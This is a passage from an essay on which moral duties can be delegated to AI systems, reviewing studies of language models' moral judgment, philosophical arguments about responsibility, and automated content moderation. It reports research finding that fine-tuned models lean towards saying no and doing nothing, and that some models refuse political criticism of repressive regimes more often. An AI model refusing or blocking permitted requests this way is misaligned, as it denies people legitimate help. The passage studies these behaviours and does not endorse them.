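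The anti-codification argument survives in part, for live judgment, which means deciding what a duty requires when no rule stated beforehand settles it. An inspector can check a dose by recalculating it, but can check a live judgment only by comparing it with someone else's. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks, and MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 of a system's 300 decisions, but only 2 decisions appear on both lists. The error rate is 0.7% if an error is a decision both reviewers reject and 6% if it is one that either rejects, and a larger sample would not show which definition is right.

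Agreement on past cases may also fail to carry over to new ones. Suppose a model has agreed with a hospital's ethics committee about 500 patients who refused treatment and explained themselves fluently. The model may have learned to respect all refusals or only articulate ones, and the committee cannot tell which from those cases. The same is true in principle of a new human member, but the other members have a good idea of how a colleague with a similar upbringing and training will treat a patient who can barely speak, and much less idea of how a model will.

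### Calculation and judgment

Some computer scientists have held that duties needing judgment differ in kind from tasks a computer can perform, and that better software would not remove the difference. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. He described deciding as calculation, which a programmer can automate, and choosing as a matter of judgment, which people acquire by living a human life. Weizenbaum recounted that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point. His objection was moral, so a computer's test scores could not refute it. He held that some tasks ought not to be given to computers, whatever computers can be told.

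In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for thinkers who care whether their picture of the world is right and will give it up if it proves wrong. He argued that the AI of the time, including deep learning, only reckoned. Caring is difficult to measure, but researchers can test one consequence of the distinction. Someone who is attending to a situation, and not merely to a description of it, should reach the same verdict when only the description changes. People do not always manage this either, so the useful comparison is between models and people.

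### How well models judge

Models do best in studies that ask people to rate the models' advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. However, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

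Meincke and colleagues avoided the problem by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters included 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Without knowing who had written what, they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's replies about equally useful. Raters who saw both replies side by side preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

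Readers may rate advice highly for the wrong reasons. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier study, in which raters compared ChatGPT's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues partly addressed it by matching the style. But none of these raters had to act on the advice, and each saw a dilemma in only one wording.

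*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how people and AI models answer moral questions when the wording changes. It covers four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and samples of between 285 and 491 people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model tends to say no both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The average gap between the two forms of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

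The models also favoured doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compares models before and after fine-tuning and traces these biases to the stage at which companies turn a model into a chatbot. The companies probably introduced them while trying to make the models behave well.

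Those models date from 2024. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten newer models, using twenty dilemmas. A model may answer "no" because it disapproves, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours whichever option is printed last, so Huang varied these separately. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the usual test, at 0.08, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, even when the options were labelled A and B. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of any kind.

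Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. The median correlation between these decisions and the same models' ratings on numerical scales was 0.87, so much of the inconsistency comes from the yes-or-no format. Delegators can avoid that part by asking for a written decision, but many automated systems use yes-or-no answers because software can act on them directly.

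A model's moral verdict can change with how a story is told and how the task is worded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models, the newest from 2025, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about what one would expect from asking again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that the moral conflict was unchanged in all of them. Some of these changes in verdict may be defensible, since the way people tell a story can be evidence of how they behaved. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. When the researchers set out the same task in three ways, only 35.7% of the verdicts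 were the same in all three.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral choices are consistent. For example, a model that rates cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than sacrilege should also rate cruelty worse than sacrilege. The researchers showed five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. The choices fitted a single ranking at least loosely in 36 of 60 sets, and firmly in 8. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of seven wrongs to the second least bad.

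*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, which could have explained the shifting rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested for this and found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of consistent rankings. When scores were averaged, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking with physical harm at the top, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Anyone who looked only at average scores before delegating to one of these three would have been reassured by a ranking that the model never used.

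However, the researchers turned reasoning off and read the model's preference from the first word of its reply, whereas a hospital or a court would presumably let a model reason before answering. On the consequence drawn from Smith's distinction, models from 2024 did clearly worse than people, and the best recent configurations do much better than those models. Huang's data do not show steady improvement, though, since some of the newest models had large biases that the older kind of test would miss.

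Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic about the parts of good judgment other than consistency. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Leading models had scored only about 60–75% against these lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists, those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rules required, often because they called for one particular line of argument. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

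AI models did the matching, rewriting and scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution. More importantly, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points. If so small a model can nearly match the leading ones, the exercise probably measures knowledge of what tends to matter in a dilemma more than skill in weighing it. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this worry the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

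Most of these tests also do not check whether a model can notice a feature that nobody has pointed out, which machines cannot do according to the anti-codification argument. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that researchers usually give models scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and seldom test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. For example, somebody who writes to a newspaper about a quarrel with a sister has already chosen what to mention, and a good adviser might ask about something the letter leaves out, such as whether the sister is ill.

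A delegator can at least check consistency mechanically. The system can judge each case twice, the second time with the facts reworded and the options in reverse order, and pass the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, and it would catch many of the failures that Cheung, Wasson and their colleagues found. It would not catch a model that is wrong in the same way every time, so the delegator still needs people to judge some of the cases themselves before they see the model's verdicts.

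## Duties that are owed by a particular person

Even a system that passed such checks would be the wrong choice for some duties. One can identify these duties by asking whether the delegator would still owe the other person something if a machine produced the same result every time. In the case of a drug-interaction check, the delegator would owe nothing more. Robert Baker needed the Tavist-D to be stopped, and a program that stopped it would have served him as well as a pharmacist.

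"Result" here means what the other person receives, such as a letter, a payment or a prison sentence. If it also included who acted, a machine could never produce the same result as a person, and every duty would count as personal.

Suppose a pharmacist dispenses the wrong medicine and asks a language model to draft a letter to the patient. If the pharmacist reads the draft, agrees with it and signs it, the letter is an apology, much as a printed card can be. But if the pharmacy's software detects the error and sends the same letter with nobody involved, no one has admitted a fault or regretted it. Most patients who found this out would probably feel that they were still waiting for an apology.

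Whether a machine can keep a promise for someone depends on what they promised. Someone who has promised to repay £50 by Friday can leave it to a standing order. Someone who has promised to visit a friend in hospital cannot send a robot instead, even if the friend would enjoy its company more. The friend might prefer the robot, though, and can release them from the promise, so a duty like this is personal only as long as the person it is owed to wants it to be.

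It is less clear whether mercy must come from a particular person. A bank could program its software to cancel the debts of customers who become terminally ill, and those customers would be as well off as if a manager had forgiven each debt. But once everyone who meets the conditions can demand the cancellation, it is closer to an entitlement than to mercy. Most debtors would probably accept the entitlement, but a prisoner seeking a pardon might not, if they also want the decision to come from someone who could have refused.

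### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that many decisions within existing relationships are personal in this way. Judges have duties to the defendants in front of them, doctors to their patients and citizens to one another. When a decision is as grave as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks the person affected deserves recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as moral agents. To show this respect, somebody has to endorse the decision for that particular person, knowing what it will do to their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In Susienka's view, an AI system cannot do it because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.

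Susienka's objection applies even when the software makes no mistake, whereas debates about responsibility gaps usually concern who should answer for one. If software sentences a defendant to life in prison, the defendant lacks recognition even if every judge in the country would have passed the same sentence. Sending all defendants to the same software would treat them equally but still not give them recognition.

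Susienka thinks that delegation also harms the dignity of the people who delegate. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person repeatedly faces the question of whether the law is good. Some jurors have refused to convict under laws they thought unjust, and some Americans disobeyed the Fugitive Slave Act. The question does not arise when a system accurately predicts what the law requires. The philosopher John Dewey thought that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and Susienka fears that people who leave such decisions to machines will lose it.

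One supporting argument is weak. Susienka objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But doctors also base a prognosis on what happened to earlier patients, and their patients would be worse off if they did not. A language model can also read everything in a defendant's file, including a letter from their mother. The main argument does not depend on this objection, because it is about who endorses the decision, whatever the evidence for it.

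The main argument also seems to permit more delegation than it first appears to. Susienka objects to people who report an AI's conclusion without making it their own. If a doctor works through an AI system's treatment plan, comes to agree with it and explains it to the patient, the doctor has arguably borne the weight. Susienka doubts that this will happen often, since disagreeing with the system takes effort and the institution probably bought it to save time. Still, the argument only rules out full delegation, in which nobody reviews the case, so an AI system could do much of the analysis.

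It is less clear which decisions the argument covers. High stakes alone cannot be the criterion, because, as Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* points out, AI systems already trade stocks, assess applicants for loans and drive cars. Susienka also requires that the decision-maker already have obligations to the person, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate.

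### Giving reasons

A judge also owes the defendant reasons for the sentence. Software can write a clear explanation, but Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine cannot give reasons. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who says that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and flee has not grasped what the words mean. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not made a claim, and nobody can blame it for being wrong.

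Sparrow and Flenady argue that an AI system's output is like a squawk until a person vouches for it. That person doesn't need to understand how the system works. It may be enough that they have seen it prove reliable over time and that their peers trust their judgment. But if somebody disputes the output, the person who vouched for it has to defend it, and can't excuse themselves by saying it came from a machine.

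Part of this argument is out of date. Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and AI agents act on their own conclusions, so some systems now do what the two-year-old failed to do. Sparrow and Flenady can still reply that nobody can hold the system responsible if it fails to stop.

A defendant who thinks the judge overlooked something needs the judge to be able to defend the decision, before a higher court if necessary. A chatbot can answer the same complaint, perhaps more patiently, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong. So a court could let a model draft the reasons if a judge is prepared to defend them as the judge's own. This argument doesn't depend on Brandom's theory of meaning.

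### Impersonal officials and what people prefer

Many people never receive this kind of attention from human officials. A judge with forty cases to hear in a morning may barely look up. Schmitz and Bryson write that Max Weber compared a developed bureaucracy to a machine, and expected officials to execute orders "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Impersonality also protects the public, because a claimant with the right documents gets the benefit even if the official dislikes them. People who have faced prejudice from officials may reasonably prefer a machine, and Susienka does not want to stop them from having an AI judge.

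Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials should keep using their own judgment, partly because any set of instructions has gaps and partly because it is valuable to have officials with differing moral outlooks. Better software can help fill the gaps. The differing outlooks protect the state as a whole, but that does not show that each claimant loses something when software decides. Someone renewing a parking permit, for example, loses nothing if software grants it.

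In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Susienka suspects this support is partly a sign of mistrust between people. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, however, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. Neither result shows how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, come closer to measuring this. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and which safeguards they offered.

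| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
| --- | --- |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human re-reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
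| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Adding a human therefore mattered about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the effects as rates of exchange, because the effects are averages across people whose preferences differ in strength and direction. The comparison does not show that applicants would accept three times as many wrongful rejections in exchange for a human decision.

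The experiment also tested why people value these safeguards. The value applicants placed on an appeal hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. If they wanted an appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The result fits the idea that people value a hearing as a sign of respect, but Wang and colleagues mention other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work well in a bad system, or may take the option to appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated.

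Another result fits Susienka's account poorly. When AI screens applicants first, it can reject people before any human sees their applications. Applicants who wanted a person to recognise them should have strongly preferred the version in which AI only makes suggestions, but they preferred it by just 3 points. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may care more about whether an employer uses humans at all than about whether a human considers their own application.

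The choices were also hypothetical, the safeguards cost nothing, and participants could not reject both systems. An employer has weaker obligations to an applicant than a judge has to a defendant, and the applicant can apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that people do not always care most about who makes the decision. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out.

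Some of the preference for humans may be a mistake. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research in which people rejected algorithms they knew to be more accurate, even when doing so left them worse off, and forgave humans more readily for the same errors. In other experiments, people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm. Preferences this unstable are poor evidence of what officials owe people. They are still relevant to whether a particular person wants to waive a duty, so there is a reason to let people choose between a human and a machine where institutions can afford to offer both.

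### The case for handing over tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sees the weight of a decision as a possible reason to delegate it. The argument begins with tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and every option leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice.

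Danaher uses a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the unmet obligation persists. If you believe you married on a Friday and then discover that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York. Moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, so the doctor still feels an obligation to the patient who died. A consequentialist could object that a doctor who saved the right patient has failed nobody. Danaher answers that few people can be certain they chose rightly, and that this uncertainty affects them in much the same way.

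People cope with such choices in three ways. Some deny the conflict, like people who worry about the climate but keep flying. Denial spares them distress but rewards ignorance, and it may fail when somebody points out the conflict. Others face the choice themselves, which develops their moral agency but exposes them to guilt and to blame for choices that had no right answer. Others delegate the choice, but delegating to other people only moves the distress to them. Facebook's moderators, for example, look at traumatic posts so that its users do not have to.

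If Danaher is right about present systems, a machine can make the choice without suffering, so delegating to it does less harm than delegating to a person. However, this benefit depends on people accepting that no one is responsible for the outcome. If the public blames a hospital's managers for every choice their software makes, the managers are no better off than before. Danaher concludes that some responsibility gaps are welcome, but only for tragic choices, and only when the systems are reliable and engage with the moral trade-offs.

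One of the four objections Danaher considers is that a lottery would do the job without any AI. Danaher agrees that it sometimes would, but thinks that dividing a budget between hospitals requires weighing reasons.

Another objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that managers who delegate an allocation to a machine remain as responsible for it as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field. They can be right to call in an arbitrator without being to blame for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

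A third worry is that companies will use the argument as an excuse. Facebook pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when critics found that the algorithms had helped advertisers place antisemitic ads. Before institutions delegate a choice, Danaher wants them to discuss openly whether it really is tragic, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm without finding anyone at fault.

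The last objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Researchers who studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. A programmer may have to write down a compromise that a human judge could leave vague. Danaher concedes much of this but replies that designers can also hide how a system weighs the considerations, and that this may sometimes be better.

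The reply about hidden trade-offs is hard to accept. An institution that chooses an opaque system so that nobody has to see the trade-off is practising something close to denial, which Danaher considers the least attractive way to cope. Opacity also makes it difficult to know whether the system engages with the trade-offs, which Danaher's own condition requires it to do. The reply to Di Nucci overlooks that the farmers can stop worrying about the boundary partly because the arbitrator has taken over responsibility for it and can explain it to them. And if blaming doctors for tragic choices is unfair, hospitals and the public could stop blaming them without adopting an AI system, though Danaher may be right that people find it easier not to blame a machine.

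Other scholars have mostly extended the argument or sympathized with it, with reservations. Reviewing it for Jotwell in 2022, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof agreed that passing content moderation to an algorithm would spare people harm if the algorithm performed equally well, but she expected to keep arguing for closing such gaps. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) drop the requirement that the choice be tragic. They hold that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, even if nobody ever finds out. If your daughter is injured in a fight and no one will ever know who started it, you still hope it wasn't her. On this view, an office that wrongly refuses benefits would do slightly less harm if software made the errors, because no clerk would have wronged anyone. Munch and colleagues offer this as only one consideration among others, and it seems small beside the claimant's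 need for someone to correct the error.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, takes a more radical view, doubting that blame does enough good to be worth protecting from AI. Even if that is right, it does not answer Susienka's complaint, which is about decisions for which nobody deserves blame.

Susienka and Danaher disagree about whether the decision-maker's burden benefits the person affected by the decision. Danaher's case is strongest for choices such as hospital budgets, which affect thousands of people whom the managers will never meet. It is weaker at the bedside, because even if software has decided which patient gets a scarce treatment, somebody still has to tell the family of the patient who won't get it, and Danaher's argument gives the doctor no reason to leave that conversation to the software.

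### Losing the skill

Danaher accepts that delegation has a drawback even when the machine chooses well, and cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor on moral deskilling. People who always delegate hard choices may lose the ability to make them, and may then start to delegate easier ones. Berber, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, raises the similar possibility that automated decisions could make people morally lazy or passive, and asks whether humanity should accept this if the world had less evil as a result.

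These are philosophical arguments, and evidence from technical skills supports them only indirectly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before and 22% after. Something other than the introduction of AI may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth is not a moral skill. The experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated show that machines can affect moral behaviour, but they measured what people did on one occasion, not whether they had lost an ability.

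If moral skill does fade with disuse, delegation will harm other people as well as the delegator. A judge who sees only the cases that are difficult for software will have had little practice on ordinary ones, and defendants in the difficult cases will suffer for it. Unlike apologizing, staying in practice does not require a person to handle every case. A court could have its judges decide a random share of routine cases before seeing the software's answer, which would keep them in practice and let the court check the software.

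## Content moderation, from matching known files to judging context

A court hears few enough cases that it can ask its judges to decide some routine ones themselves. A large social media platform might receive 100 million posts in a day. If moderators spent a minute on each, the platform would need more than 200,000 moderators working eight-hour shifts without a break, and nearly everything they saw would be harmless. Platforms therefore handed most of this work to software years ago. Machines already made most moderation decisions by 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board as a panel of outside experts to review its decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding.

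A platform has to remove what the law or its own rules forbid and leave everything else alone. When it removes a post, it owes the user an explanation and a chance to object. Platforms use different tools for these duties, and a post reaches them in a fairly standard order. The Al-Shifa Hospital case, which went all the way to the Oversight Board, concerned a video of a strike during Israeli military operations in Gaza in 2023.

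### Fingerprints of known files

Moderation software usually starts by comparing an upload with files that people have already judged. It computes a hash, a short string of numbers that serves as the file's fingerprint, and looks for it in a database. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture. An engineer has to decide how far two hashes may differ and still count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

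Removing known child-abuse images is the moderation duty that comes closest to being mechanically checkable, because whether an image matches depends only on the file, the database and the software's settings. Ordinary users have no lawful reason to post such an image, so the software does not need to understand the caption or know who wrote it. Each automatic match also spares someone from looking at the image again.

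Before an image's fingerprint enters the database, a human analyst at an organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, views the image and judges whether it is illegal. The software then applies that judgment to every copy, even if the analyst was wrong.

One wrong entry in a bank of forbidden images can cause many wrongful removals. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to such a bank. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The software had matched the cartoon correctly each time, but Meta had failed to keep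 the bank accurate, and it did not measure how accurate its banks were for each of its rules.

The Board recommended that Meta recheck any banked image if users often win appeals against its removal. Meta accepted this in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Companies also share their file fingerprints. CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, noted in its comments on the case that Meta takes part in a shared database of terrorist material. One wrong entry there could lead several platforms to remove a lawful video, and its owner might have to appeal to each separately.

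### When a match does not settle the matter

Software can find twenty seconds of a film in an upload about as reliably as it finds an abuse image. But the law allows people to quote, criticise and parody other people's work, and a parody may contain the same twenty seconds as a pirated copy. A match therefore shows that the upload contains part of the film, but not whether the user was entitled to use it.

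The EU's 2019 copyright directive nevertheless requires large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that the owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul this requirement as a threat to free expression, but the Court refused in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022). According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the Court noted that platforms currently seem to have no valid alternative to automatic recognition and filtering. However, the Court reiterated in its press release that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with free expression. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, takes this to mean that a filter must be able to recognise lawful content and must not block it automatically. The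 Court also said that nobody can require a platform to block uploads that it would have to assess independently to find out whether they were unlawful.

The Court therefore let platforms delegate clear cases to the filter, but not doubtful ones. It did not say what error rate would be adequate. Germany's version of the rules replaces part of this standard with a rule that software can apply. It presumes, for example, that an upload is lawful if it takes no more than 15 seconds from a film, uses less than half of the work, combines it with other material and earns little or no money. A longer parody can be lawful too, but the user has to flag it as such. Some results are arbitrary, because the rule treats a 15-second clip differently from a 16-second one.

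### Scores and base rates

The Al-Shifa video was new, so fingerprint matching would not have helped. For new material, platforms use classifiers, programs trained on posts that people have labelled. A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a particular rule. The software removes a post that scores above one threshold, and may send it to a person if it scores only above a lower one. The duty at this stage is to detect violations, and the platform can check how well the software does this by having people review a sample of what it flagged and what it let through.

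A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 0.1% of 100 million posts break a rule, a classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95,000 posts correctly and 999,000 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that break the rule | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Posts that do not | 999,000 | 98,901,000 |

The classifier flags 1,094,000 posts, and fewer than 9% of them break the rule. Lawful posts outnumber violations by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among lawful posts produces more false flags than there are violations. A platform that removed every flagged post could truthfully report that its classifier judged 99% of the 100 million posts correctly, even though more than nine in ten of its removals were mistakes.

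A rate of 0.1% is realistic for some rules. TechRound reports that in early 2025 bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, and violent or graphic material about 0.09%. These are shares of views, but the shares of posts are probably of a similar order of magnitude. Violations are more common elsewhere, or under broader definitions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7% of randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky were unsafe, based on hand labelling by two researchers. At that rate, the same classifier would be right about 73% of the posts it flagged.

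A platform can also raise the threshold so that the software flags fewer posts. If the classifier in the example still caught 95% of violations, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful post in 1,000 for half of its flags to be correct, and only one in 20,000 for 95% of them to be correct. By the calculation for clean samples, reviewers would have to examine about 60,000 lawful posts and find no false flags to be reasonably sure that the error rate was as low as one in 20,000. In practice, a higher threshold also lets more violations through, so the platform has to decide whether it is worse to miss violations or to flag lawful posts.

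When the war in Gaza began, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for its violence and hate speech classifiers on posts from Israel and Gaza. It missed fewer violations as a result, but removed a great deal of lawful material. Its software removed a video from Al-Shifa Hospital because of a classifier's score, then rejected the user's appeal on the same basis. No person looked at the video at either stage. Meta's Oversight Board later overturned the removal.

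Arabic speakers had experienced this before. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a two-part article from another American digital-rights group, cites leaked Meta documents showing that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the platform. If so, the figure fits the pattern in the table, though the leak predates today's language models.

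Wrong removals can also add up, because Meta counts violations as strikes against an account and software can issue strikes faster than a user can contest them. Some errors can't be fully reversed, since a witness who has been killed or has fled cannot appeal. EFF quotes a 2020 Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is lost when platforms automatically remove extremist material.

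### A model that reads the rules

Platforms increasingly add a language model that takes the written policy as input along with the post. A company has to retrain a classifier when a rule changes, but it can give a language model the new text. The model can also take into account a caption or a joke that the classifier missed.

How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a language model re-examines the 1,094,000 flagged posts and also catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would confirm 90,250 real violations and 9,990 false ones, so 90% of the removals would be right. But the posts the classifier wrongly flagged are the ones that look like violations. In one of the Board's early cases, a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allowed nipples in that context and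 the picture was headed "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. If the language model confirmed 30% of the wrongly flagged posts, only 23% of the removals would be right.

A second look ought to help most in telling incitement from reporting or satire, since the same words can be a threat, a quotation in a news story or a joke. Software can also miss incitement. Meta's software once left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and referred to "curtains that hang themselves". A reader had to combine those words, none of them hateful alone, with the picture and the author's admission of transphobia in their profile to see that the post was urging transgender people to kill themselves.

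*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, reports that platforms mostly give their frontline reviewers no discretion. Platforms write their policies as black-and-white codes so that different reviewers will reach the same result, and only small specialist teams consider what a rule is for. A model that replaces a frontline reviewer therefore has to apply a code, which is much easier to delegate than judgment. But a correct application of the code can still be a bad decision. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board thought the bullying rule may have strictly required the removal, but overturned the decision because it ignored the wider context.

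*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested something similar with slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use among themselves. Even systems that were reasonably good at recognising reclaimed uses tended to treat them as hateful. Evidently, a system can recognise the context without acting on it, and whether it acts may depend on whether the policy makes an exception. Specialised moderation models were not consistently better than general ones. ShieldGemma did better than its general-purpose relative, but WildGuard had the lowest accuracy, at 37%.

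*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that AI "can only look backward", while meaning depends on the moment and the speaker's intention. This is overstated, because a platform can add last week's new code word to the policy it gives the model. But somebody still has to notice the word and decide whether people are using it to attack others or to complain about being attacked.

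Meta's own measurements are more encouraging. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers in internal tests and found 10% more violations. In earlier tests that Meta (2026) described, newer systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Human reviewers are the right baseline, and these results suggest that the models are better at much of the routine work. The results don't show how many errors remain, or whether satire and Arabic news footage account for a disproportionate share of them. Some Meta employees complained to the Financial Times that the models were blocking harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta disputes this.

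There is also some evidence of political bias in language models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers models from five companies. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that these models refused to write political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Board did not test what content the models would remove, so a platform that uses one of them as a moderator has good reason to test that.

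### Which posts reach a person

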